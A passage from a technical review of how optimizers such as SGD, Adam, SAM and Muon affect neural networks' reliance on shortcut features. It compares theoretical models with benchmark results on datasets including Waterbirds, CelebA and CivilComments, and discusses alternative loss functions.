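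Early in training, the weights on the shortcut and the XOR pattern both grow exponentially, at similar rates. But the shortcut also receives a constant push at every step that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, which gives it a long head start. The push is larger because $x_3$ agrees with the label across most of the data, while the XOR pattern affects a neuron's gradient only through inputs that leave the neuron close to its activation threshold.

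Learning the shortcut then hinders learning the XOR pattern. Once the weights on $x_3$ are large, the network classifies the matching examples correctly and confidently, so under the logistic loss they produce almost no gradient and contribute almost nothing to learning XOR. The mismatched examples still have a high loss, but there are too few of them to compensate. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the matching examples and 0% on the mismatched ones. This happens within a number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

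The theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where SGD trains both layers from small initial weights using a large, fresh batch at every step. It also makes the strong assumption that the mismatched share $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so that mismatched examples become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough constant share of mismatched examples, SGD eventually learned XOR but also kept the shortcut, with one group of neurons responding to XOR and another to $x_3$.

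LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a simplified model of a single neuron that suggests how much the mismatched share matters. After the shortcut has stopped growing, the XOR weights grow at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.28 if 5% of the examples are mismatched and about 0.09 if 1% are, so learning the intended rule would take roughly three times as long at 1%.

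The paper studies only SGD. It shows that training with SGD can make a nonlinear network with a standard loss rely on a shortcut, but not that Adam would avoid this on the same data. Adam might remove the shortcut's early advantage by rescaling the steps, but it would also enlarge the steps on the random bits, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD with Adam on data with planted shortcuts. In the simplest experiment, a small network had to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, every zero had a small red patch in the top left corner, and every one or two had a green patch. The researchers swapped the colors in the test images. The network trained with SGD got 66.6% of the test images right, and the one trained with Adam got 86%. A network that used only the patch would have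 got every test image wrong, so both had learned something about the digits. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, against 84% for the Adam network, as one would expect if SGD had learned the simpler rule.

A harder test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photo of a car or truck in the bottom half. The photo always determined the label. The digit matched the label in 95% of the training images in one version and 99% in another. The researchers trained ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, two standard convolutional networks, with five random seeds each.

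They then measured each network's worst-group accuracy as trained and again after last-layer retraining, which means freezing every layer except the last and fitting a new last layer on a balanced dataset, in which the digit no longer predicts the label. If the retrained network does well, the frozen layers must already have represented the photo in a form that a linear classifier can use.

| Network and share of matching digits | SGD, as trained | Adam, as trained | SGD, retrained | Adam, retrained |
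| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.81% | 14.17% | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 60.42% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.24% | 9.60% | 59.25% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 47.60% | 69.11% |

Adam's advantage after retraining is large and appears in every row. Before retraining, however, the Adam networks also mostly fail. Random guessing would score 50%, so a ResNet-18 that scores 14% is following the digit on about 86% of the images in its worst group. When 99% of the digits match, the two optimizers score almost the same, near zero. This is at least consistent with the XOR model, in which the intended rule takes much longer to learn when mismatches are rarer.

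Last-layer retraining measures what a network represents, whereas its accuracy as trained reflects what it uses. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the two can differ when separate neurons carry the shortcut and the intended feature, because a new final layer can give more weight to the useful neurons. But retraining that layer takes balanced data, so a developer has to know what the shortcut is. A developer who doesn't know, and deploys the network as trained, gets the 14% accuracy.

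The learning rates are also a problem for this comparison. For these networks, the paper lists one initial learning rate per optimizer, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. The SGD value is low for training a ResNet from scratch. Barsbey and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone reduces reliance on spurious features, so some of the gap may come from SGD's low learning rate rather than the form of its update.

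The researchers did search over learning rates in their third planted test, and Adam still did better. The inputs were lists of 50 bits. A complicated function of eight of them (the core function) determined the label, and one other bit (the spurious bit) agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers retrained the last layer to predict either the core function or the spurious bit, and measured how well the predictions correlated with that target. The correlation with the core function was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam, while the correlation with the spurious bit was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Both sets of networks learned the spurious bit early in training, but the Adam networks then largely lost it while the SGD networks kept it.

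This is some of the best evidence for Adam, because the network both learned more of the core feature and retained less of the shortcut. The size of the gap depends heavily on the starting weights, though. Across four ways of choosing them, the core correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 for SGD and from 0.84 to 0.89 for Adam. The headline comparison uses SGD's worst case. On a harder version with nine core bits, the gap was again wide, with 0.23 for SGD and 0.70 for Adam.

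### Standard benchmarks

Results on benchmarks with more natural shortcuts are less uniform. Besides Waterbirds, Vasudeva and colleagues used three datasets. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of race, gender or religion. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks four times per optimizer.

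| Dataset | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 71.95% ± 0.94 | 73.44% ± 2.57 | 85.74% | 86.33% |
| CelebA | 67.64% ± 3.09 | 68.19% ± 2.66 | 93.73% | 94.10% |
| MultiNLI | 54.38% ± 1.59 | 67.21% ± 1.93 | 80.17% | 81.78% |
| CivilComments | 43.72% ± 4.22 | 69.64% ± 2.18 | 72.99% | 83.71% |

The paper describes Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better than SGD's on these datasets. That's hard to accept for the two image datasets, where the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The differences on the two text datasets are far too large to be noise, but they may arise because the text model was BERT, a transformer, and SGD often trains transformers poorly. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy is also 11 points lower, so its network may be worse overall. MultiNLI is more convincing because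 the average accuracies differ by less than two points while the worst-group accuracies differ by 13.

The search over settings also slightly favored Adam, because the researchers tried two learning rates for Adam and only one for SGD on all four datasets. For the image datasets, they took the SGD rate from earlier work. They then picked the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Choi and colleagues could change optimizer rankings substantially by changing the search range, so a wider search for SGD would be worth running before anyone relies on the MultiNLI gap.

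Vasudeva and colleagues deliberately chose settings where a simplicity bias is harmful. They note that this bias can help a network generalize within the training distribution, and they don't claim that Adam is always the better choice.

### How SAM holds back well-learned features

SAM's designers wanted flat minima, but Springer and colleagues proposed that it also has a separate effect on features. They explained it with a network whose last layer combines one easy feature and one hard feature, $f = v_e\Phi_e + v_h\Phi_h$. Here $\Phi_e$ and $\Phi_h$ are the values that the earlier layers compute, and $v_e$ and $v_h$ are the last layer's weights. Under the logistic loss, the gradient for the earlier layers' weights $\theta$ is

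$$\nabla_\theta L = -y\;\sigma(-yf)\,\bigl(v_e\nabla_\theta\Phi_e + v_h\nabla_\theta\Phi_h\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-yf)$ sets how much the example contributes to the update, and it is close to zero for an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. The terms in brackets set how much of the update goes to each feature.

SAM computes this gradient after a short step uphill, which weakens the most useful feature the most. Suppose an example with label +1 has $\Phi_e=3$ and $\Phi_h=1$, both last-layer weights are 1, and SAM changes only the last layer, with $\rho=0.3$. The uphill step lowers $v_e$ to about 0.72 and $v_h$ to about 0.91. The hard feature's gradient now has 1.27 times the weight of the easy feature's gradient, where before they were equal. The score $f$ also falls from 4 to about 3.05, so the example counts 2.5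 times as much as it would under SGD. The network can therefore keep learning the hard feature from examples that the easy feature already classifies correctly, which does not happen in the XOR model.

Springer and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a point's position along a line and its position on a spiral each determined the label. SGD and the simplified SAM both classified the data perfectly, but the SGD network represented the spiral badly. Modifying SGD to imitate either of SAM's two effects improved its representation of the spiral, and imitating both matched SAM. In networks trained on real photos, the researchers confirmed that SAM spreads influence more evenly across examples. They couldn't check the other effect there, because an ordinary network doesn't keep its features in separate places.

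Their main measure on real data was probe error, the error of a linear classifier that they trained on the network's final features with balanced data. This is the same idea as last-layer retraining, except that the probe can target either feature. They reported these results for a ResNet-18:

| Feature | Probe error, SGD | Probe error, SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA: hair color (the label) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
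| CelebA: gender (the usual shortcut) | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds: bird type (the label) | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds: background (the usual shortcut) | 21.8% | 19.7% |

SAM improved the representation of both the intended feature and the shortcut on both datasets, and on CelebA the shortcut gained more. Springer and colleagues classify the shortcuts, gender and background, as the *hard* features because the SGD networks represented them less well than the intended features, hair color and bird type. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which the network relies on the shortcut because it is easier to learn. On these datasets, an optimizer that favors hard features would favor the shortcut.

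Springer and colleagues state that probe error measures how well a network represents a feature, regardless of how much its classifier relies on it. They present SAM as a way to get better features for later retraining, and didn't set out to show that a SAM network depends less on backgrounds when used without retraining. Another experiment further supports their claim about features. On three collections of images in different styles, such as photos, cartoons and sketches, they trained a network on all styles but one and then fitted a new last layer on the remaining style. SAM's features gave higher accuracy than SGD's, typically by one to three percentage points.

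These experiments date from 2024 and used small networks on reduced images. SAM also had more chances to do well in the hyperparameter search, because the researchers tuned its neighborhood size $\rho$ as well as the learning rate. The results give developers who can retrain the last layer on balanced data a reason to try SAM, but they are much weaker evidence that SAM makes a network safer to deploy without that retraining.

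### Muon on corrupted images and text

Muon evens out the patterns in a weight matrix's gradient, so we might expect a similar benefit. Ruan and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photos, and tested them on versions of the photos with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and repeated each run with three seeds. The figures below are average accuracies on the damaged photos.

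| Network | SGD | Adam | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 31.85% | 28.49% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 49.22% | 54.12% | 55.84% |

Muon has the highest average on both networks, but on the ResNet it leads SGD by only a third of a percentage point, and SGD was slightly better on blurred photos. The ranking of SGD and Adam reverses between the two architectures, so anyone who had tested only the ResNet would have concluded that Adam learns the least robust features.

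For text, Ruan and colleagues added typing errors to web pages and measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model better predicts the next piece of text. A 124-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 37.89 when trained with Muon and 39.70 with Adam. The gap was similar for a larger model, but that result comes from a single run. The researchers left out SGD because it doesn't train such models effectively.

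They also measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions the networks' internal features vary along. Averaged over the layers of the vision transformer, it was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. This is consistent with the idea that Muon makes a network learn a wider range of features. But in the forgetting experiment by Pascanu and colleagues, Shampoo, a close relative of Muon, produced features that varied along fewer directions than SGD's. Both findings may be right, since the networks and tasks were very different, but they don't yet support a general rule that Muon-like optimizers learn more diverse features.

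A theoretical model in the same paper gives a reason for Muon's advantage. The classes come in groups, as breeds of dog do. Each input has one component of strength $a$ that its whole group shares and another of strength $b$, at least as large as $a$, that belongs to its class alone. With $n$ classes per group, a linear classifier separates the groups more strongly than the classes within them, by a factor of

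$$\frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b}\ \text{ for Muon}, \qquad 1+\frac{an}{b}\ \text{ for Adam}.$$

If $a=b$ and $n=100$, these factors are about 10 and 101. Muon therefore gives relatively more weight to the details that distinguish one breed from another. Ruan and colleagues proved that, when the number of groups and the number of classes per group are both large, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at the same training loss. Its average margin is also larger than gradient descent's, except when the training loss is extremely small. The theorem covers only a single linear layer and optimizers without momentum. Both components of the input are reliable, so the setup contains no shortcut.

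The experiments don't contain one either. Damaging a photo makes its features harder to see, but it leaves their relation to the label alone. A blurred cow still stands on grass. A classifier that used only the ground could do very well on blurred photos, perhaps even better than one that used the animal's outline, because large patches of green survive blurring. It would still get every cow on a beach wrong. Typing errors have the same limitation: they make "not" harder to read without changing how often it signals a contradiction. A network can therefore be very resistant to corruption and rely completely on a shortcut. (A network that is simply better at recognizing objects will also tend to score higher on damaged photos, so accuracy on damaged photos has to be compared with accuracy on clean ones before it says much about robustness.)

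It is also unclear whether Muon's advantage came from evening out the singular values, because Ruan and colleagues compared complete optimizers, which differ in other ways too. A more direct control would keep the patterns in Muon's update but replace their equal strengths with random or inverted ones. In the earlier two-by-two example, inversion would make the weaker pattern three times as strong as the other. If networks trained this way did just as well on damaged photos, equal strengths would not explain the advantage, and there would be less reason to expect Muon to balance a shortcut against the intended feature.

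## The case that SGD can protect against shortcuts

SGD's narrower focus helps when the feature it learns first is the core feature. In that case, an optimizer that learns the features more evenly gives the shortcut extra influence. Dragutinović and colleagues base their case for SGD on this possibility. They see simplicity bias as a curriculum in which a network trained with SGD passes through a series of simple solutions before it reaches a complicated one. A simple solution may contain structure that also works on new kinds of data. Muon lowers the loss faster because it avoids these stages, and they argue that this can cause the network to miss that structure.

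### A strong and a weak pattern

The mathematics concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions. With two weight matrices, $U$ and $V$, the output for an input $x$ is $VUx$. The network can only compute linear functions, but it learns differently from a one-layer model because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. The correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data form a matrix, and each singular value $s$ of that matrix is the strength of one pattern for the network to learn.

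Let $\sigma$ be the strength that the network has learned so far, which rises from nearly zero to $s$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma).$$

Growth is proportional to $\sigma$ itself, so a pattern stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly. The wait is proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting value. Spectral gradient descent, the simplified Muon, removes this dependence on size. In each layer, every unfinished pattern grows at the same constant rate, so after time $t$ the two layers each contribute a factor of $t$, and

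$$\sigma = \min(t^2,\, s).$$

Each pattern follows the same curve until it is complete, which takes time $\sqrt s$. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026) finds the same reversal, with gradient descent completing the larger patterns first and Muon completing the smaller ones first.

Suppose one pattern has $s=9$ and another has $s=1$. Both start at 0.001 under gradient flow and at zero under spectral gradient descent.

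| | Strong pattern ($s=9$) | Weak pattern ($s=1$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient flow: time to reach 90% of $s$ | 0.63 | 4.55 |
| Spectral: time to reach $s$ | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient flow: strength learned at time 1 | 9.00 | 0.007 |
| Spectral: strength learned at time 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two methods' time units aren't comparable, but we can compare the order in which they finish learning the patterns. At time 1, gradient flow has finished learning the strong pattern and barely begun the weak one, while spectral gradient descent has finished learning the weak pattern and learned a ninth of the strong one.

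Suppose the strong pattern is the shortcut, the weak one is the core feature, and the learned strengths contribute to a single score. If training stops at time 1 and the shortcut then reverses, the gradient-flow score is $0.007-9$, which is clearly wrong, while the spectral score is $1-1$, a tie. If the strong pattern is the core feature instead, the gradient-flow score is $9-0.007$, which is clearly right, and the spectral score is again a tie. As in the earlier example with five features, which optimizer is better depends on which feature is the shortcut.

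In this example, the difference disappears if training continues, since both methods end with strengths of 9 and 1 and make the same predictions. The theorems also assume uncorrelated input features, whereas a shortcut and a core feature that always agree are perfectly correlated. The example is therefore only an analogy for shortcut learning. The order in which features are learned might still matter at the end of training, because a feature learned early can hold back a later one, as the shortcut did in the XOR model. A core feature learned first could hold back a shortcut in the same way.

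### Digits with an added pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a small convolutional network, using full Muon and ordinary small batches. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image, at a location that depended on the digit, so that every 4 had it in one place and every 7 in another. Both the handwriting and the pixel then predicted the label perfectly. (The network could use the pixel's location because its last two layers were fully connected.) The researchers chose each optimizer's learning rate from a sweep and trained for 10 epochs. They tested the networks on four sets of images:

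| Test set | Added pixel | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | matches the digit | the digit (the pixel agrees) |
| Digit only | none | the digit |
| Misaligned, label = digit | belongs to the digit one lower | the digit |
| Misaligned, label = pixel | belongs to the digit one lower | the pixel's digit |

The misaligned images are the most informative because the handwriting and the pixel indicate different answers. At the end of training, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite, even though both had the same architecture and training images. The first two test sets show when this difference arose. The SGD network did equally well with and without the pixel until its digit-only accuracy peaked, so it was relying on the handwriting until then. The Muon network's scores on the two sets diverged earlier.

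The researchers also fitted a linear classifier to each network's last hidden layer. It recovered both the digit and the pixel perfectly throughout training, whichever optimizer they used. So the SGD network also represented the shortcut, but relied on it less in its answers. The experiment is therefore more relevant to shortcut reliance than most of the evidence for Muon, which measures what a network represents or how well it handles damaged images.

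But SGD's advantage depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on the digit-only images. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD's peak fell below Muon's. We would expect this from the example with strengths of 9 and 1, if a faint pixel is the weak pattern and a very bright one is the strong pattern.

The result also shows that "simple" can mean either easy to describe or learned early by gradient descent. A single pixel is much easier to describe than the shape of a handwritten 7, so a bias toward simplicity in that sense should always favor the pixel. In the linear theory, though, gradient descent learns strong features first, and a single faint pixel accounts for very little of the variation between images. SGD offers some protection against shortcuts like this, which are easy to describe but weak.

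Adam did worse than SGD in the standard version of this test. This is evidence that Adam does not always resist shortcuts better than SGD, despite the results of Vasudeva and colleagues. Dragutinović and colleagues note that the sign-based version of Adam follows exactly the same path as spectral gradient descent in a simplified linear network, so Adam should also lose SGD's ordering.

In further runs, only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel, and the network had to read the handwriting in the rest. All three optimizers then reached almost perfect peak accuracy on the digit-only images. As before, SGD did best on the harder misaligned images when the pixel was faint, and a brighter pixel hurt it more than it hurt Muon or Adam.

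### Choosing a checkpoint

Much of this evidence consists of peak accuracies, meaning each network's best result when tested on shifted images every 100 batches. A developer could not find that peak without labeled images that lack the pixel, and a developer who had such images could train on them instead. Ordinary validation images wouldn't help, because the pixel matches the digit in those too. Peak accuracy may also overstate SGD's performance in particular. If SGD learns the core feature first and the shortcut later, its accuracy on shifted images will be high in between, and the peak will come from that stage even if it is brief.

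Dragutinović and colleagues have a partial reply. They extended the run to 100 epochs to see whether the SGD network would eventually switch to the pixel, and it didn't. Its accuracies on the misaligned images leveled off while it still favored the handwriting, so the preference doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. This result also goes beyond the linear theory, in which the two methods eventually reach the same solution.

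But the long run compares only SGD and Muon on the standard task, so it doesn't check the results for Adam's peak, other brightness levels or imperfect correlations. Muon also used a weight decay of 0.1, while the paper lists none for SGD. Over 100 epochs, that difference could affect which feature dominates, so it would be worth repeating the run with matched weight decay.

### Combinations missing from the training data

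The other part of the argument concerns structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues used a routing task with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 in its own code, and all destinations have the same four target vectors. The network is linear, with an encoder for each source, a decoder for each destination and one shared matrix in between. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs: source 1 with destinations 1 and 2, source 2 with destinations 2 and 3, and so on. A network can memorize those pairs separately or translate every source into a common code, but only the common code works for the other 35 pairs.

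The network trained with SGD gave the right outputs for the unseen pairs, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairs just as well but did poorly on the unseen ones. Under SGD the shared matrix ended with a rank of about 4, which is all that four numbers require. Its effective rank was much higher under spectral gradient descent. The researchers attribute this to how fast different components grow. Under SGD, a component shared by many pairs grows faster than one that serves a single pair because it receives gradient from all of them. Spectral gradient descent grows both at the same speed, which removes this advantage.

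A second task used a two-layer transformer and full Muon. The numbers 1 to 8 form a circle, and each training sequence moves around it in steps of a fixed size. With a step of 3, for instance, a sequence that starts at 1 continues with 4, 7, 2 and 5. The transformer saw forward steps of 1, 2 and 3 and backward steps of 1 and 3, and then had to continue sequences with a backward step of 2. With SGD, it did this nearly as well as it continued sequences with a forward step of 2. With Muon, it did badly. The result was the same when the researchers held out the backward step of 1 instead, and when they gave each layer three or four attention heads instead of two. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier items to use.)

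Dragutinović and colleagues suspect that Muon spreads related steps across separate heads. In a simplified model of attention, they show that gradient flow learns one head at a time, whereas spectral gradient descent learns them all together. But Muon also failed when each layer had only one head, so spreading steps across heads can't be the whole explanation. AdamW, which failed on the original task, did better on the unseen step when the researchers switched on the transformer's weights gradually, head by head. This is a stronger hint that order matters, though AdamW's success varied a lot with the learning rate. Presenting the steps to Muon in a gradual order didn't help.

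SGD's success on this task disappeared when the researchers replaced the squared-error loss with cross-entropy (the standard loss for classification), normalized the activations in each layer, or added feed-forward layers. Smaller attention heads also caused problems. Large language models normally use cross-entropy, normalization and feed-forward layers, so the number-cycle result gives little reason to expect that SGD would find shared structure in them. SGD's failures aren't evidence for Muon, because neither optimizer generalized to the unseen step after any of the first three changes.

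These experiments were all very small, each taking minutes on a single graphics card, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't settle how Muon behaves at a larger scale. Somewhat larger experiments point the other way. Ruan and colleagues froze networks that they had trained on ImageNet and fitted new linear classifiers for satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon's features matched or beat those from SGD and Adam in all eight pairings of network and task. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Muon learns features that don't transfer, although it doesn't test unseen combinations.

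Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD, because training becomes unstable. For language models, their argument is therefore more useful as a warning about Muon than as a recommendation of SGD.

### Batch noise and memorization

The learning-time theorems assume that each step uses the whole dataset. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that small batches can restore some of SGD's ordering to Muon. Muon discards the size of each pattern's gradient and keeps its direction, but in a small batch the direction is partly random. A strong pattern still gets pushed the right way most of the time, while a weak one gets pushed the wrong way almost as often as the right way. If the true gradient of a pattern is $a$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$ (tau), the average push is

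$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small. For gradients of 9 and 1 and a noise level of 10, the average pushes are 0.63 and 0.08. Without noise, both would be 1.

In a simplified linear model, this noise also changed the final solution. Full-batch sign descent fitted the data with many nonzero weights, while small batches recovered the few weights that had generated the data. The effect in language models seems to be small. When Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 162-million-parameter model with Muon, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank of its weights by about 0.6%, or 0.3% when they also scaled up the learning rate. They didn't test shortcuts. In the digit experiment, Muon still didn't favor the handwriting with batches of 64 images, so noise may weaken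 the contrast with SGD without removing it. Because batch size can affect Muon's bias, a developer can't infer that bias from the update rule alone.

Another worry about Muon is that it may make memorization easier. A network that can easily memorize the exceptions to a shortcut is under less pressure to learn the core feature. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained language models on a mixture of normal text and text with its tokens shuffled. The shuffled text has no grammar or meaning to learn, so a model can only memorize it. They then gave each model 128 tokens from a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next eight exactly.

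| Optimizer | Normal text | Shuffled text | Final training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

The Muon model memorized more of the shuffled text than the other two and did worst on normal text. But the models' training losses were far apart, and all three learned normal text before they began to memorize shuffled text, so the SGD model may have memorized less partly because it was at an earlier stage of training. Being at an earlier stage wouldn't easily explain why it did better on normal text, unless memorizing the shuffled sequences displaced some of what the other models had learned. Comparing the models at equal training loss would help separate these explanations.

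### Adam and irrelevant frequencies

Researchers found a related weakness in adaptive optimizers before Muon existed. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. The networks were similarly accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers then added random noise to the images, or tiny changes chosen to cause errors. SGD had the highest average accuracy under these disturbances on all seven datasets, according to a later summary, *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2024). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the average was 55.7% for SGD, 45.3% for Adam and 47.6% for RMSProp.

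Ma and colleagues propose an explanation based on spatial frequencies. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). They removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, either the finest or the faintest, and accuracy on unmodified test images hardly fell, so the networks evidently didn't need those frequencies. But when they added noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time, the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp were much more sensitive to noise in the higher bands than those trained with SGD. Noise in the lowest band affected all the networks about equally.

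A row of three pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose brightness always changes by equal steps along the row, as in (3, 1, −1), so the zigzag pattern (1, −2, 1) never occurs in the training data. For a linear model with squared-error loss, the gradient is a combination of training inputs, so it contains no zigzag either. If the gradient is (3, 1, −1), for example, multiplying it by (1, −2, 1) entry by entry and adding up gives zero. The sign update for that gradient is (1, 1, −1), and the same calculation gives −2, so sign descent has put weight on a pattern absent from the data. This weight does not affect training or ordinary test images, but it changes the output when noise introduces a zigzag.

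The training data don't determine this weight, just as they don't determine $a-b$ in the cow-and-camel example. Gradient descent leaves the weight at its starting value, whereas sign descent changes it as a side effect of learning something else. This is a real advantage for SGD, but it isn't protection from shortcuts as such, because using a shortcut lowers the training loss and using an irrelevant frequency doesn't. The advantage also isn't universal. Ma and colleagues found it in vision transformers too, but in the later ImageNet tests by Ruan and colleagues, transformers trained with Adam did better on damaged photos than those trained with SGD.

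Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested a wider range of shifts, with five optimizers and more than 20,000 trained models. When they picked models by accuracy on the shifted data, SGD or one of its momentum variants did best on 10 of 12 tasks. When they compared models with equally high accuracy on ordinary validation data, SGD with momentum beat Adam on 11 of 12. SGD's advantage here therefore doesn't depend on having the shifted data, which a developer would lack.

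In one task, which resembles the cow-and-camel problem, the researchers replaced the background of each test photo with the background of another. SGD with momentum scored 80.1% and Adam 77.9%. On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, SGD with momentum scored 57.7% and Adam 46.8%, the opposite of the ranking Vasudeva and colleagues found. The two groups used different language models, search ranges and measures of accuracy, and the reversal suggests that neither ranking is a stable property of the optimizers.

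The clearest exception was Colored MNIST, where SGD gave no protection against a strong shortcut. Color predicts the label in training, but the relation reverses in the test. With a four-layer network, plain SGD scored 34.0%, Adam 73.9% and RMSProp 89.3%. Naganuma and colleagues think the SGD networks learned the color, while the adaptive optimizers memorized the training images, including some with deliberately wrong labels, and so avoided the shortcut by accident. They put the best possible score for a network that has learned the data's rules at 85%, so choosing models by their test accuracy probably inflated RMSProp's score.

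## The case that other training choices matter more

SGD, Adam and Muon have each come out ahead in some comparisons and behind in others, sometimes on the same dataset. The optimizer's effect may be real but depend on the task. A more skeptical reading is that other choices account for most of the differences: the training data, the loss function, the learning rate, the length of training, and which weights are trained. Several of these have changed shortcut reliance more than switching optimizers typically does. In one experiment, restricting which weights could change eliminated an optimizer's lead.

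### The loss function

In Waterbirds the bird itself determines the label, so a network could fit the training data perfectly without using the background. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that networks use such shortcuts anyway because they are trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that this combination leads a linear classifier to the L2 maximum-margin solution. That solution can favor a shortcut even when the core feature always predicts the label correctly.

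In a small example dataset, every training example has a core feature equal to its label and a shortcut feature of strength 10. The shortcut agrees with the label except in ten mismatched examples. Each of those ten also has a separate noise feature of strength 20, which lets a classifier memorize it. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs weights of length 1 to give every example a score of 1 toward its correct label. The L2 maximum-margin classifier achieves the same scores with weights of length 0.31. It puts a weight of about 0.09 on the shortcut and on each noise feature, and 0.10 on the core feature. Because the shortcut is ten times as strong as the core feature, it contributes 0.90 to the score of a matching example, while the core feature contributes 0.10. A new mismatched example has none of the memorized noise, so it scores $-0.90+0.10=-0.80$ and is misclassified.

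Adam's L-infinity solution is hardly different. It gives every feature the same weight, 1/11, and the new example scores −0.82.

Puli and colleagues proved a similar result for gradient descent on data with random noise in every example. The result requires a strong shortcut, few mismatched examples and many noise features. In their simulation, a linear classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples but got fewer than 40% of test examples right when the shortcut's relation to the label reversed.

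They propose losses that stop rewarding confidence beyond some point. One of them adds a penalty to the logistic loss:

$$\log(1+e^{-yf}) + \lambda f^2.$$

Here $f$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$, this loss is lowest when $yf$ is about 1.2, which pushes all examples toward the same score. A classifier that relies on random noise can't easily give them the same score, because the noise differs from one example to the next. If there are more examples than features, only the core feature can make all the scores exactly equal. Large networks have more weights than examples, so for them the evidence comes from experiments.

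The table shows worst-group accuracy for cross-entropy and for four losses of this kind.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | The four alternative losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Every run used Adam, so the optimizer can't explain the gains. The averages come from only two seeds, and the CelebA baseline varied a lot between them. Still, the gains on the two image datasets are several times larger than the differences of less than two points that Vasudeva and colleagues found between Adam and SGD. On CivilComments, the gains are smaller than the published gaps between optimizers, which are 26 and 11 points, though those two gaps favor different optimizers.

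The alternative losses also helped when the researchers tuned them without labels for the shortcut. Without those labels, cross-entropy scored 57.5% on CelebA and the alternatives scored 70.3% to 76.7%. A developer could therefore benefit from these losses without knowing what the shortcut is.

### How often the shortcut fails

Cross-entropy isn't the whole explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that a linear model can prefer shortcuts under squared-error loss too, although that loss penalizes scores that are too high. They model the data as clusters. Most examples belong to large clusters where the shortcut holds, and the exceptions form small ones. If the cluster centers are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the trained model's weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

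$$\frac{\pi}{V+\pi},$$

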